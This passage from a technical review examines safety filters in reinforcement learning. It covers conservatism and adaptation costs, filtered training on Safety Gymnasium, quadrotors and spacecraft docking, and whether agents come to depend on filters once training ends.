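Oh and colleagues describe their proof as the first of its kind and say that Hunt and colleagues could not establish optimality because they did not characterise the largest safe set. The two results do differ in this way, but the step from one to the other is short. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) had also come close to Oh and colleagues' result in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, for problems with finitely many states and actions. They split the value of an action into a reward part and a safety part, which is 0 if the agent can still avoid all damage with certainty and −∞ if it can't. A learner can estimate the two parts separately, and they proved that their combined algorithm converges to the values of the best safe policy. The algorithm starts without a filter, so it must take some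 unsafe actions to learn which ones are unsafe, but this requires fewer samples than finding the best policy.

The 2025 theorem is more general, covering continuous states, any convergent learning algorithm and a filter built by someone else. It also states the convergence condition more carefully. Hunt and colleagues assume only that an algorithm finds the best policy in the original environment, which doesn't guarantee that it will find the best policy in the filtered one.

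A safety filter has no conservatism cost if it allows every action of one best safe policy, even if it blocks other safe actions. In the dry cliff world, a filter that closed every cell except the ledge, the start and the goal would have no such cost, while one that closed only the three ledge cells would reduce the return by a third. Designing such a filter is difficult because nobody knows the best route in advance, since finding it is the agent's job. Oh and colleagues recommend using the most permissive safe filter available, which is sound advice because adding policies to the permitted set can never lower the best return in it.

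Whether a filter is perfect also depends on what its designer knows. Alshiekh and colleagues proved that their shields interfere as little as possible for a given model. A shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, that action could make a violation unavoidable. One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank whose valve, once open, has to stay open for three seconds. Up to 2 litres flow in each second and perhaps none flow out, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. If the inflow never actually exceeded 1 litre per second, opening the valve at 96 litres would be safe. The shield would still forbid it, and any return lost as a result would be a conservatism cost caused by the model.

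### The Safety Gymnasium experiment

Oh and colleagues tested their approach on two Safety Gymnasium tasks, using a simulated car with two driven wheels. In the Goal task, the car must reach a fixed target without hitting four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the Circle task, it earns reward by driving fast along a circle and must not cross the wall around it. SAC agents trained for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle, with five random seeds for each method.

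The car's sensors produce 40 readings in one task and 72 in the other, far too many for an exact calculation of the largest safe set. The researchers therefore trained neural networks in simulation to approximate the value function V and a fallback controller, and built two filters from them:

- The value-based filter passes the agent's action as long as the network's estimate of safety is above a threshold.
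- The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback controller. It passes the action if the simulated car safely comes almost to a standstill.

Errors in the value network can make the value-based filter pass an unsafe action. The rollout-based filter runs the fallback in a simulator and checks the result, so a badly trained fallback makes it reject more actions but doesn't make it less safe. But this filter needs an accurate simulator at every step.

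Two baselines had no filter. One was SAC with episodes that ended at the first violation. The other was CPO, from *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), which tries to keep the expected cost of violations within a set limit.

| Method | Violations during training | Final return on Goal | Final return on Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, rollout-based filter | none | about the same as SAC alone | clearly the highest |
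| SAC, value-based filter | some, but fewer than either baseline | about the same as SAC alone | about the same as SAC alone |
| SAC alone | most on Circle | level with both filters | below the rollout-based filter |
| CPO | most on Goal | lower at 100,000 steps; level after longer training | very low at 150,000 steps; level with SAC alone after longer training |

No violations occurred under the rollout-based filter, which is consistent with the theorem's safety claim. The filter was not perfect in the theorem's sense, though, because it rejects any action after which its own fallback cannot stop the car within 100 steps, even if a better controller could keep the car safe.

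On Circle, the agent with the rollout-based filter also learned substantially faster than the others. Oh and colleagues attribute this to the task's geometry. An agent that tries to drive faster along the circle often hits the wall, and the filter turns those failed attempts into useful driving experience. On Goal, the direct path often misses the obstacles anyway, so the agent had less to gain from the filter.

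These step and violation counts cover only the agents' own training, not the filter's. The filter's fallback controller took 2 million steps to train, 13 to 20 times as many as the agents needed for their tasks. A designer can reuse the controller for many tasks, but only if they share the same dynamics and the same failure set. The value-based filter's thresholds were tuned for the highest return and fewest violations on these same tasks, which probably makes its results look a little too good.

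### Did filtering match unconstrained performance?

The paper's discussion of its results concludes that filtered agents matched or outperformed "unconstrained baselines", but neither baseline was unconstrained. CPO had a cost budget, and SAC faced the hidden penalty of early endings described in the previous section. The abstract of the version that Oh and colleagues published in July 2026 uses the more accurate phrase "unfiltered baselines".

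The constraints themselves probably reduced the best achievable return only slightly in these two tasks. In this version of Circle, the circle lies entirely inside the wall, so the car can follow the most rewarding path without violating a constraint. In the Circle task as Ji and colleagues describe it, the walls cut across the circle, so the best safe path differs from the best path overall. *Constrained Policy Optimization* included similar Circle tasks, where the best unconstrained behaviour violated the constraints. In such a task, a filtered agent would have lost return even with a perfect filter.

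The theorem does not explain the filtered agent's lead over the SAC baseline on Circle. A filter cannot raise the best achievable return, because any behaviour possible with the filter is also possible without it. The baseline must therefore have fallen short of its own best policy, either because it learned poorly or because the threat of losing an episode made it too cautious. Baselines often fall short in this way. In one of Ji and colleagues' tasks, where a simple robot pushes a box, an agent with a cost limit achieved 5.3 times the return of a PPO agent that ignored safety, and stayed within its limit.

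Matching a baseline is therefore weak evidence that an agent has reached the safe optimum. A direct test needs a system whose safe optimum is known, such as Zhang and colleagues' moving point from the previous section. In that system, the agent trained through an exact filter almost matched the best safe controller. This result supports the theorem better than the Safety Gymnasium results do, though the system is much simpler.

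### The earlier view that filters limit performance

Oh and colleagues cite *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020), among other works, for the view they dispute. Its argument covers only filters that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, used with agents whose learning ignores the replacement. It does not claim that filters always limit performance.

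Suppose an agent estimates the value of a sharp left turn at 10, but the turn is unsafe. The filter substitutes the nearest safe action, a slight left turn worth 2, even though a right turn is also safe and is worth 8. Gros and colleagues solve this by having the agent choose the highest-valued safe action. For methods that adjust a policy gradually, they derive corrections to the learning rule. So they too hold that an agent can reach the best safe performance if its learning takes the filter into account.

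The problem disappears in the filtered process of the 2025 theorem because the agent values each proposal by what happens after the filter acts. It learns that proposing a sharp left turn is worth only 2, so it proposes the right turn instead.

Other statements of the earlier view concern filters that engineers add after training. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues write that the separation between controller and filter often degrades performance, and they study training with the filter as a remedy. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (November 2026) still titles its bound on lost return "Performance–Safety Trade-off". The bound applies to a fixed policy that the filter alters, so it is compatible with the theorem, which does not cover such policies. Training with the filter can make a large difference in practice. In the simulated competitive games of *Turning Safety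 into Competence* (2026), adding a filter to finished policies raised their safety rates by up to 22.4 percentage points, but their win rates remained well below those of a policy trained with the filter.

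## What happens when a filter is added to an already trained policy?

A policy that learned without a filter usually earns less reward with one. The filter changes some of its actions, which can put the agent in situations the policy never learned to handle. Retraining with the filter in place recovers part of the loss. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured both effects in 2024 on a small quadrotor, the Crazyflie 2.0, first in simulation and then in real flights.

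### The quadrotor experiment

The simulated drone had to fly a figure-eight path once in 5 seconds. The path had an amplitude of 2 metres along one horizontal axis, 0.5 metres along the other and 1 metre vertically. At each of 250 steps the drone earned

r = exp(−2‖p − p_ref‖²),

where p is its position and p_ref the point it should have reached, so perfect tracking would return 250. The position limits were 5% tighter than the path, which meant that no policy could follow the path exactly without breaking them. Other limits applied to speed, tilt and rate of rotation.

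The filter was a predictive one that planned 20 steps (0.4 seconds) ahead. All policies learned with PPO. Four versions trained without the filter and lost β points of reward for each step in violation, with β set to 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1. The other four trained with three changes:

- **Filtered actions.** The filter corrects unsafe actions during training. The learning algorithm stores the action that the policy proposed, together with the reward and next state that followed from the corrected one.
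- **Penalised corrections.** The reward falls by α times the squared size of the correction, with α set to 0.1, 1, 10 or 100.
- **Safe resets.** Each episode starts from a state for which the filter can find a safe plan. If it finds none, the program draws another state at random.

The researchers trained each version with five random seeds and tested it from 100 safe starting states. The returns below leave out all penalties. Jerkiness is the rate-of-change measure described earlier, calculated with the filter on.

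| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Jerkiness | Training steps in violation | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, β = 0 | 200.2 ± 17.1 | 222.1 ± 13.7 | 16.4 | 82.8% | 2.3 ms |
| No filter, β = 0.01 | 208.3 ± 15.5 | 229.0 ± 10.1 | 10.0 | 78.0% | 2.7 ms |
| No filter, β = 0.1 | 210.3 ± 14.4 | 222.2 ± 10.9 | 4.7 | 67.0% | 2.8 ms |
| No filter, β = 1 | 199.1 ± 15.6 | 206.8 ± 14.6 | 3.2 | 74.5% | 2.8 ms |
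| Filter, α = 0.1 | 212.6 ± 13.8 | 11.2 ± 15.7 | 9.4 | 0.23% | 14.6 ms |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214.1 ± 14.0 | 31.2 ± 44.8 | 7.5 | 0.22% | 11.6 ms |
| Filter, α = 10 | 210.7 ± 14.0 | 210.7 ± 50.0 | 3.8 | 0.22% | 13.5 ms |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202.4 ± 13.4 | 202.3 ± 19.1 | 3.0 | 0.22% | 12.6 ms |

### How much return did the filter cost?

Switching the filter on cut the return of policies trained with neither filter nor penalty from 222.1 to 200.2, or about 10%. Policies trained under the filter with α = 1 reached 214.1. Training with the filter recovered 13.9 of the 21.9 points lost, and those 13.9 points are an estimate of adaptation cost.

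The data don't show how much of the remaining 8 points is constraint cost, conservatism cost, or adaptation cost that further training would have removed. Even the total is uncertain, because 222.1 was not the best return possible without a filter. The policies trained with β = 0.01 scored 229.0, and the remaining gap from that score is 14.9 points.

The position limits probably explain little of the lost reward. A drone that followed the path as closely as these limits allowed would always stay within about 11 centimetres of it, and even at that distance would still earn 97% of the reward. If the constraints themselves lowered the reward, the limits on speed, tilt or rotation are more likely responsible, but the published figures count all violations together.

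A simple penalty for violations achieved much of the same improvement. With β = 0.1, the policies matched the return of the unpenalised ones without the filter, but adding the filter lowered their return by only 11.9 points, to 210.3. This improvement is almost three quarters as large as the one from training under the filter. With β = 1, the filter lowered the return by only 7.7 points, but these policies were already poor without the filter, and their return with it was 199.1.

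The ranges of all the filtered returns overlap. The figures after the ± signs, presumably standard deviations, combine variation between seeds with variation between starting states. If nearly all of it comes from the starting states, the 13.9-point gain has a standard error of about 1 point and is clearly real. If nearly all of it comes from the seeds, the standard error is about 10 points and the gain could be chance. All the versions flew from the same 100 starting states, so comparing them state by state would help, but the table gives only overall figures. The 3.8-point lead over the best penalised version is much weaker evidence.

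The average return of policies trained under the filter with α = 1 collapsed to 31.2 when the filter was removed. Hamilton and colleagues found a similar dependence on the filter in some of their agents. For policies trained with α = 10, removing the filter left the average return unchanged but increased the spread from 14 to 50 points. Every version broke the limits when flying unfiltered, so even the policies that kept their return needed the filter for safety.

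### Chatter

A policy that has not learned to respect a limit keeps steering towards it, so predictive filters can cause the same chatter as switching filters. Chatter can undermine the safety guarantee, because rapid reversals may cause larger prediction errors than the designer allowed for.

*Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, a 2023 paper from the same group, found that chatter occurred even when the filter had a nearly exact model of the system. The cause was the standard objective, which minimises only the current correction. As a result, the filter doesn't intervene until the drone is very close to the limit, and then has to correct it sharply.

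In one test, a conventional controller tried to fly a real Crazyflie drone past its position limit. Adding the standard filter raised jerkiness from 2.6 to 30.3, and the drone swung back and forth near the limit by 16.3 centimetres on average. A modified filter used the weighted sum of predicted corrections over the next M steps as its objective. With M = 10, it reduced the swing to 3.6 centimetres and jerkiness to 6.2. It intervened at 194 of 497 steps, compared with 76 for the standard filter, because it began correcting earlier. In simulation, the M = 10 version took 60% longer to compute than the standard filter, while a version with M = 2 took 7% longer.

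The 2024 study used M = 1 in training and M = 2 in its tests. Even so, the policies trained with neither filter nor penalty had a jerkiness of 16.4, compared with 7.5 for those trained under the filter with α = 1. Heavier penalties of either kind made flight smoother but, beyond a point, also lowered the return. Raising α from 1 to 100 cut jerkiness to 3.0 and lowered the return by 11.7 points.

### Fewer steps, slower steps

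Training with the filter reached a return of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps than standard training, but probably took about twice as long because each step took five times as long. It needed only 1.8 times fewer steps than the fastest-learning penalised version, so it took nearly three times as long as that version.

The result depends on how long a step takes without the filter. The filter added about 9.3 milliseconds, so if an unfiltered step takes t milliseconds, filtering saves time when

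(t + 9.3) ÷ 2.5 < t,

which means t must exceed 6.2 milliseconds. The simulator was faster than that. A real drone controlled 50 times a second takes 20 milliseconds per step whatever the computer does, and the filter could run within that interval. Training there would keep the full saving in steps, and the drone would also avoid the crashes that come with unfiltered learning.

In the second, slower simulator, which Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used to train policies for the real drone, unfiltered training steps were only 13% faster than filtered ones. They attribute the smaller difference to the simulator, which also ran the Crazyflie's onboard software. Judging by their figures, another reason is that the filter itself added only 2 milliseconds. It used a simpler, linear model with six state variables instead of twelve, and planned 10 steps ahead instead of 20. If filtering had again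 cut the number of training steps by a factor of 2.5, it would have more than halved the training time, but the paper gives no such figure for this task.

A later experiment with a drifting car had a similar overhead. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), training took 16 hours 43 minutes without a predictive filter and 19 hours 15 minutes with one, an increase of 15%. The filtered agent reached comparable performance in fewer episodes. The paper suggests that engineers could remove the filter after enough training if computing time is short, but they would lose the safety guarantee.

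### Real flights

The real drone flew a flat figure-eight twice in 15 seconds, with a maximum return of 375. The researchers made five flights with each version, always with the filter on. Policies trained with neither filter nor penalty averaged 263.5, and those trained under the filter with α = 1 averaged 316.1, a gain of 20%, compared with 7% in simulation. The researchers suggest that the filter was more conservative on the real drone and so changed the behaviour of unprepared policies more.

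But a policy trained without the filter and with β = 1 reached 311.7, only 4.4 points below the best. A penalty alone could therefore produce most of the 20% gain. The published results include no unfiltered returns from the real drone, so they do not show how much the filter itself reduced the return there.

The researchers made two concessions to get these results, and both weaken the claim to absolute safety. The first was to soften the limits. A strict predictive filter has no solution when every plan it can find breaks a limit. The softened filter can choose such a plan, though its optimisation heavily penalises the violation. This is why policies trained under the filter still broke limits during training, at 0.22% of steps in the first simulator and 6.3% in the second with α = 1. No violations occurred in the simulated tests with the filter on.

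The second concession concerned the error bound, the largest difference between predicted and actual motion that the filter allows for. The largest error the researchers observed on the real drone was 0.1267, about six times the value in the first simulator. Because the data contained many outliers, they instead set the bound at 0.0515, the average error plus three standard deviations. The guarantee requires that errors never exceed the bound, but they had already observed one 2.5 times as large. The return of 316.1 therefore comes from a more permissive filter than an absolute one. Using the observed maximum would have required a larger safety margin and probably lowered the return.

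### Other policies and other filters

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 found losses ranging from almost nothing to complete task failure. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, a simulated quadrotor tried to follow a vertical loop that rose half a metre above a ceiling it was not allowed to cross. Adding the filter only after training kept every flight safe, but tracking was 41–45% worse than when the policy had trained with the filter in place. The filter was identical in both cases, so the difference is adaptation cost. This cost may be larger than in the 2024 study partly because of a more powerful training method, which could calculate how a small change in the proposed action would alter the filtered one instead of learning this by trial and error.

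Retraining is harder for policies that imitate human demonstrations, because people rarely record demonstrations with a filter running. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, added filters to diffusion policies, neural networks that turn random noise into a short sequence of actions. In one task a robot arm sorted red blocks while a person took green ones from the same table. Over 30 attempts per method, the results were:

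| Filter | Task success | Time in an unsafe state |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 67% |
| Barrier filter | 43% | not reported |
| Braking along the planned path | 80% | 0% |

The barrier filter pushed the arm away from the person, often into positions that the demonstrations did not cover, and the policy struggled to recover. The braking filter slowed or stopped the arm but kept it on its intended path. The policy used only camera images and joint angles, not speeds, so slowing the arm did not give it unfamiliar inputs. The average success rate over four real-world tests was 79% without a filter and 80% with braking.

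The braking filter may still have slowed the arm's work, because these success rates don't measure time spent waiting. The method suits moving obstacles better than fixed ones. An arm that stops for a person's hand can continue once the hand has gone, but a fixed obstacle would block its path for good.

*Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* reports this kind of deadlock in its parking experiments. A trained policy could steer a simulated car into any of four parking spaces and ranked the options at each step. When a wall blocked the side the policy initially ranked highest, a filter that followed only the top-ranked option stopped the car safely but never parked it in 50 attempts. A filter that considered all four options together parked the car 48 times when planning 1 second ahead and 50 times when planning 2 seconds ahead. The policy was the same throughout, so changing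 the filter recovered the lost performance without retraining.

The planning horizon also mattered. With the wall removed, the single-option filter still failed every time with a 1-second horizon but succeeded every time with a 2-second horizon. None of these filters caused a collision. However, the new filter is not absolute, because it is not guaranteed to find another safe plan at the next step.

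### Cheaper filter computation

In the parking tests, the filter that weighed all four options in a single optimisation took about 80 milliseconds per step. Another method, which filtered each option separately and then chose the best, took 237–351 milliseconds on average. The car acted every 100 milliseconds, so only the first could have kept up on that computer. Römer and colleagues' filter was much faster because it only had to check a braking manoeuvre. Each check took 0.20 milliseconds, plus about 5 milliseconds whenever the planned path changed, while the barrier filter took 0.64 milliseconds.

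Training puts different demands on a filter, because modern simulators run thousands of copies of a robot at once. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, avoided optimisation software altogether by using a barrier filter with a single constraint. If the constraint on a velocity v is a·v ≥ b and the proposed v breaks it, the nearest velocity that satisfies it is

v + (b − a·v) a / ‖a‖².

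A computer can evaluate this formula for 4,096 simulated robots in parallel. In the navigation task, the constraint covered only the nearest obstacle or wall. The model also assumed that the robot could change velocity instantly, so a heavy vehicle would need a more complicated filter.

*Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to any number of constraints. Usually only a few constraints affect the corrected action at a given moment, and once those are identified, the filter can calculate the action with a formula. It reuses the same set of constraints at the next step, checks whether the result is still optimal, and runs the full optimisation only if it is not. For three simulated quadrotors flying among 16 obstacles, the filter needed the full optimisation at 112 of 2,000 steps and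 ran 6.74 times faster on average. The slowest steps are no faster, because they include both the failed check and the full optimisation, so the method helps more in training than on a real machine.

Predictive filters are harder to speed up because they plan many steps ahead. *Residual MPC* (2025) ran predictive controllers, which solve similar optimisation problems, for 1,000 simulated robots at once. A graphics processor ran them about 2.5 times faster than a conventional processor, but they still added significantly to training time. The filter in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* simulates a learned fallback controller instead of searching for a plan. It took 0.62 milliseconds per decision for the ten-variable quadrotor, and 0.82 milliseconds with two added walls and nearly three times as many inequalities. Training the task policy through this filter took 12.75 hours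 on one graphics processor, and 14.38 hours with the walls.

Faster hardware can now also compute exact safe sets quickly enough for real-time control, though only for small systems. Engineers have usually computed these sets once, before a mission, using fixed assumptions about disturbances such as wind. *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) recomputed them during operation, 112 times a second for a problem with three state variables and 61 times a second for one with four. A filter could then use the current wind instead of the worst wind expected all day, which should make it less cautious. But the computation still grows exponentially with the number of variables. The four-variable problem took 16 milliseconds with 31 grid points per variable. At the same resolution and time per grid point, five variables would take about half a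 second and six about 15 seconds.

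## Do agents trained under a filter learn faster, and can they do without it afterwards?

Agents often learn faster under a filter, but a penalty for unsafe behaviour can produce much of the same gain. Agents trained with a filter and no penalty often fail when the filter is removed. The most detailed evidence comes from a 2022 study in which Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents. Later experiments confirm that agents can come to depend on the filter, but contradict the study's ranking of learning algorithms.

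### The 880-agent study

The study used three tasks. In one, the agent had to keep a pendulum within 1 radian (57°) of upright for 200 steps. In the other two, set in two and three dimensions, a spacecraft started at rest 100 to 150 metres from another and had to come within 20 metres of it at less than 0.2 m/s. Arriving faster counted as a crash. The filter enforced a speed limit that fell with the distance d in metres:

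v ≤ 0.2 + 0.00205d.

The speed limit was 0.41 m/s at 100 metres and still 0.24 m/s at 20 metres, so obeying it was not enough to dock. The agent had to learn the final braking itself.

Hamilton and colleagues tried explicit and implicit versions of both a Simplex filter and a barrier filter on the docking tasks. The explicit versions used a formula for the safe set, while the implicit versions simulated the fallback. On the pendulum, they tried only an implicit Simplex filter.

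The docking agents trained in five ways:

- without a filter or a penalty;
- without a filter, but with a penalty for violations;
- with a filter and no penalty;
- with a filter and a penalty for interventions;
- with a filter and corrected actions, meaning that the learning algorithm recorded the filter's action as if the agent had chosen it.

Each combination of task, filter, training method and learning algorithm (PPO or SAC) had ten agents with different random seeds. After training, each agent attempted its task 100 times with the filter and 100 times without it. The table gives the percentage of successful dockings for PPO agents, first with the filter on and then with it off.

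| Task and filter | No filter, no penalty | No filter, penalty | Filter, no penalty | Filter, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, explicit Simplex | 60 / 47 | 67 / 68 | 85 / 83 | 88 / 89 |
| 2D, implicit Simplex | 73 / 27 | 91 / 93 | 92 / 34 | 73 / 46 |
| 2D, explicit barrier | 61 / 37 | 68 / 69 | 96 / 23 | 93 / 80 |
| 2D, implicit barrier | 49 / 20 | 78 / 76 | 96 / 19 | 95 / 77 |
| 3D, explicit Simplex | 28 / 23 | 90 / 89 | 60 / 55 | 94 / 93 |
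| 3D, implicit Simplex | 35 / 27 | 81 / 79 | 50 / 44 | 89 / 92 |
| 3D, explicit barrier | 44 / 28 | 88 / 89 | 68 / 54 | 89 / 89 |
| 3D, implicit barrier | 3 / 26 | 3 / 80 | 3 / 0 | 3 / 0 |

### How much did the filter help?

The filter's 21-point lead in the top row may be due to chance. Agents penalised for interventions docked in 88% of trials, and agents that had only a penalty for violations docked in 67%. But each row has its own set of unfiltered agents, so the study in effect trained the violation-penalty group four times in 2D. Tested without a filter, these four identically trained sets docked in 68%, 69%, 76% and 93% of trials, a spread of 25 points.

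Averages over the four 2D rows are steadier. With the filter on, agents trained with both the filter and the penalty docked in 87% of trials, compared with 76% for agents trained with the penalty alone. With the filter off, the figures were 73% and 76%. Training under a filter therefore helped only when the filter stayed on afterwards.

The penalty made more difference than the filter. In 3D it raised the unfiltered agents' average success from 26% to 84%, while agents with a filter and no penalty never exceeded 68%. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that designing the reward well generally matters more than exploring safely.

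The results on learning speed are learning curves, with no count of the samples needed to reach a target. PPO agents learned the pendulum task with fewer samples when trained under the filter. In the docking task with the explicit Simplex filter, agents trained with both the filter and a penalty learned at about the same rate as agents trained with the penalty alone.

The penalties taught agents to stay well below the speed limit, which slowed docking in a way the success rate doesn't measure. A spacecraft flying at the limit needs about 310 seconds from an average starting distance. In 2D, agents trained with the explicit barrier filter and no penalty averaged 327 seconds. With an intervention penalty, they averaged 512 seconds, and agents trained on the violation penalty alone took 771 seconds without a filter.

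The fast agents may have broken the speed limit slightly, though, which would mean the explicit barrier filter was not absolute in practice. Their average return with the filter on was −18.8, and only the deduction for speeding is large enough to explain that. The deduction is 0.1 points or a little more per step, which suggests about 200 steps above the limit in each run.

PPO agents performed much worse when trained on actions the filter had corrected. They docked in no trials with the explicit Simplex filter in 2D, and in at most 3% of trials with any filter. On the pendulum, they earned 851 of a possible 1,000 points with the filter and 307 without it, while the other PPO agents earned about 988 with or without it. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that frequent interventions stopped the agents from exploring alternatives.

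Another possible explanation is that PPO assumes its own policy chose the recorded actions. If an action from the filter turns out badly, PPO moves the policy away from that action, but the data don't include what the agent proposed. In 2D docking with the explicit Simplex filter, the average correction grew to 12.8, although the thrusters' stated range was −1 to 1. SAC, which is off-policy and so can learn from actions its policy didn't choose, earned 985 points on the pendulum with corrected actions.

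### What does a fall in success show?

Agents trained with the implicit Simplex filter and no penalty succeeded at 2D docking 92% of the time with the filter and 34% without it. Whether an agent became dependent on the filter varied with its random seed.

A fall of this kind doesn't prove that training under the filter did any harm. Agents that had never trained with a filter docked in 27% of trials without one and 73% with one, so the filter made the task easier for them too. Without the filter, the filter-trained agents did slightly better than these agents. They needed the filter because they had never learned to control their speed, which unpenalised training without a filter had not taught either. Training with the explicit barrier filter, however, did seem to leave agents worse off. They docked in 23% of unfiltered trials, compared with 37% for agents that had never used it.

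Penalising agents for filter interventions made them less dependent on the filter, but not reliably. With the implicit Simplex filter, penalised agents did as well in 3D without the filter (92% success) as with it (89%), but in 2D their success fell from 73% to 46% when it was removed. Agents can also dock successfully while behaving unsafely. Penalised agents trained with the explicit barrier filter still docked in 80% of 2D trials without it, but they exceeded the speed limit on 153 of 391 steps on average.

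The pendulum agents barely depended on the filter, except for PPO with corrected actions. All the others earned at least 98% of the maximum return with or without it. By the end of training they triggered the filter less than once per run, so removing it changed little. The quadrotor policies in the previous section had to follow a path that ran beyond their position limits, and their return collapsed without the filter. Agents are probably more likely to depend on a filter when the task keeps pushing them against their limits.

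### Late switching and early correction

Hamilton and colleagues recommend the explicit Simplex filter for training. They compared agents that had been penalised for interventions, and tested them without the filter. Agents trained with barrier filters began to dock earlier in training, but those trained with Simplex filters reached high returns sooner and were more likely to dock in the end.

Their explanation is that a Simplex filter intervenes only at the last moment, which lets the agent try more actions and collect more varied data. A barrier filter steers the agent away from the boundary earlier, so the agent collects more near-duplicate samples and learns less from each one.

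The results support the idea that barrier filters restrict agents more than Simplex filters do. In 2D, agents trained on the violation penalty broke the speed limit about once per run when they flew without a filter. With the same kind of agent, the explicit Simplex filter also intervened about once per run, but the explicit barrier filter intervened 135 times, so nearly all of its corrections changed behaviour that was already safe.

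But the recommendation holds only if the filter is removed after training. With the filter on, penalised agents trained with barrier filters docked in 93–95% of 2D trials, and those trained with Simplex filters docked in 73–88%. On these figures, an operator who intends to keep the filter would prefer a barrier filter.

One of the 3D comparisons is also unusable. The implicit barrier filter intervened at practically every step, regardless of what the agent proposed. Under it, three groups of PPO agents with different training had the same average return to four decimal places, because the filter was controlling the flight. It also cut the success rate of agents trained with the violation penalty from 80% to 3%. The filter was either extremely conservative or faulty, so the comparison is weak evidence about early correction in general.

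### Did filters help PPO more than SAC?

The 2022 study found that PPO gained more from filters than SAC did, and attributed the difference to how the two algorithms explore. PPO learns from the actions of its current policy, so a filter that steers it towards success gives it successful behaviour to learn from. SAC is also rewarded for trying varied actions, but the filter prevents it from carrying out the unsafe ones. If the data doesn't mark interventions, SAC has trouble learning which of its proposed actions the filter changed.

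The docking results don't show whether this explanation is right, because SAC hardly ever docked, which left little success for a filter to speed up. Agents with neither filter nor penalty succeeded in at most 0.3% of 2D trials and 4% of 3D trials, and no SAC group exceeded 11% under any conditions. Most of the penalised agents stayed in space until the 1,000-step limit. In a footnote, Hamilton and colleagues say that the reward values had been chosen for PPO, which helps explain SAC's difficulty.

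The same problem affects their finding that dependence was more common with PPO. SAC agents had almost no docking success to lose, but removing the filter still sharply lowered their returns. In 2D, with the implicit Simplex filter and no penalty, SAC's average return fell from 0.5 to −49, and PPO's from 2 to −22.

Only the pendulum allows a fair test of success, since both algorithms solved it. There the unpenalised filter slowed SAC's learning and helped PPO, as the explanation predicts, although their final returns were almost equal. But even this comparison was uneven, because SAC used a discount factor of 0.99 while PPO used 0 and so optimised only the immediate reward.

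### Filters and the timing of control

*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, May 2026) found a benefit from filtering that a penalty alone did not provide. The study trained agents to choose both a control action and how long to hold it. Longer intervals are better because each update uses sensing, computing and communication. If a simplified model predicted too large a tilt, a fallback controller took over and returned to the shortest interval. The agent lost 100 points for each intervention.

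The researchers then disabled the override and its penalty together. They also tested a method that replaced the override with a penalty whose size changed during training. The table shows average intervals over three seeds.

| System | Override and penalty | Neither | Adjustable penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.385 s | 0.266 s | 0.304 s |
| Cart balancing a pole | 0.308 s | 0.167 s | 0.149 s |
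| Quadrotor moving in a vertical plane | 0.281 s | 0.222 s | 0.188 s |

The fallback took over on at most 2% of steps in these tests, so most of the improvement must have come from what the agents learned in training. The override and the penalty were removed together, so it is unclear which was responsible. With the adjustable penalty, intervals on two of the three systems were shorter than with no safety measure, and the quadrotor's tilt still exceeded the threshold on 35% of steps. This suggests that the override was responsible, although the adjustable penalty differed from the fixed one.

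The benefit disappeared on a more complex quadrotor that moved in three dimensions. Without the override and penalty, the average interval was about 0.310 seconds, compared with 0.302 with them, but the drone tilted roughly twice as much. That result comes from one seed, and the fallback had no stability proof for this system.

Haroon and colleagues also found the opposite ranking of algorithms from the 2022 study. On the pendulum, PPO's best interval was only about 0.09 seconds, while SAC reached 0.379 seconds and DQN, another off-policy algorithm, reached 0.397. They attribute the difference to the large but rare penalties, which are easier to learn from when an algorithm stores and reuses past experience. Neither ranking is likely to hold in general, since the reward design plausibly explains each.

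### Learning speed in other recent experiments

In most newer experiments, filters speed up learning or leave it about the same. Agents in the navigation task of Yang and colleagues (2025) learned faster with a filter than without one, whether or not they also had a penalty.

*Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Walter, Markgraf and colleagues, 2025) tested filters with algorithms that calculate directly how a change in an action would alter the reward. On three control tasks, filtered training matched or exceeded unfiltered training in sample efficiency and final performance. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that shielded agents in a grid world with lava earned high rewards early in training. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward but kept entering the lava. The shields in that test tolerated a small risk,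 so they were not absolute.

One experiment points slightly the other way. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) used a task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. Within 4,000 training steps, 20 of 30 shielded agents reached the goal at least once, compared with 23 of 30 unshielded agents. This difference could easily be chance. All 30 shielded runs had no violations, compared with 9 of the unshielded runs.

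Training with the filter can also greatly improve the final result if the filter will stay on. Zhang and colleagues had a simulated car drive in a circle under a learned filter. Agents that trained through the filter scored 19.2, while agents that had not adapted to it scored 9.0. The unadapted agents' scores varied widely across three seeds, but the gap between the groups was about twice the standard deviation of those scores.

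### Can training replace the filter?

Yang and colleagues designed CBF-RL so that a robot could eventually work without its filter. During training, a barrier filter corrects the agent's actions, and the agent receives a penalty based on how far each action it proposes violates the barrier condition. They compared four versions in 1,000 random navigation tests.

| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
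|---|---|---|
| Neither filter nor penalty | not reported | 51.4% |
| Penalty only | not reported | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

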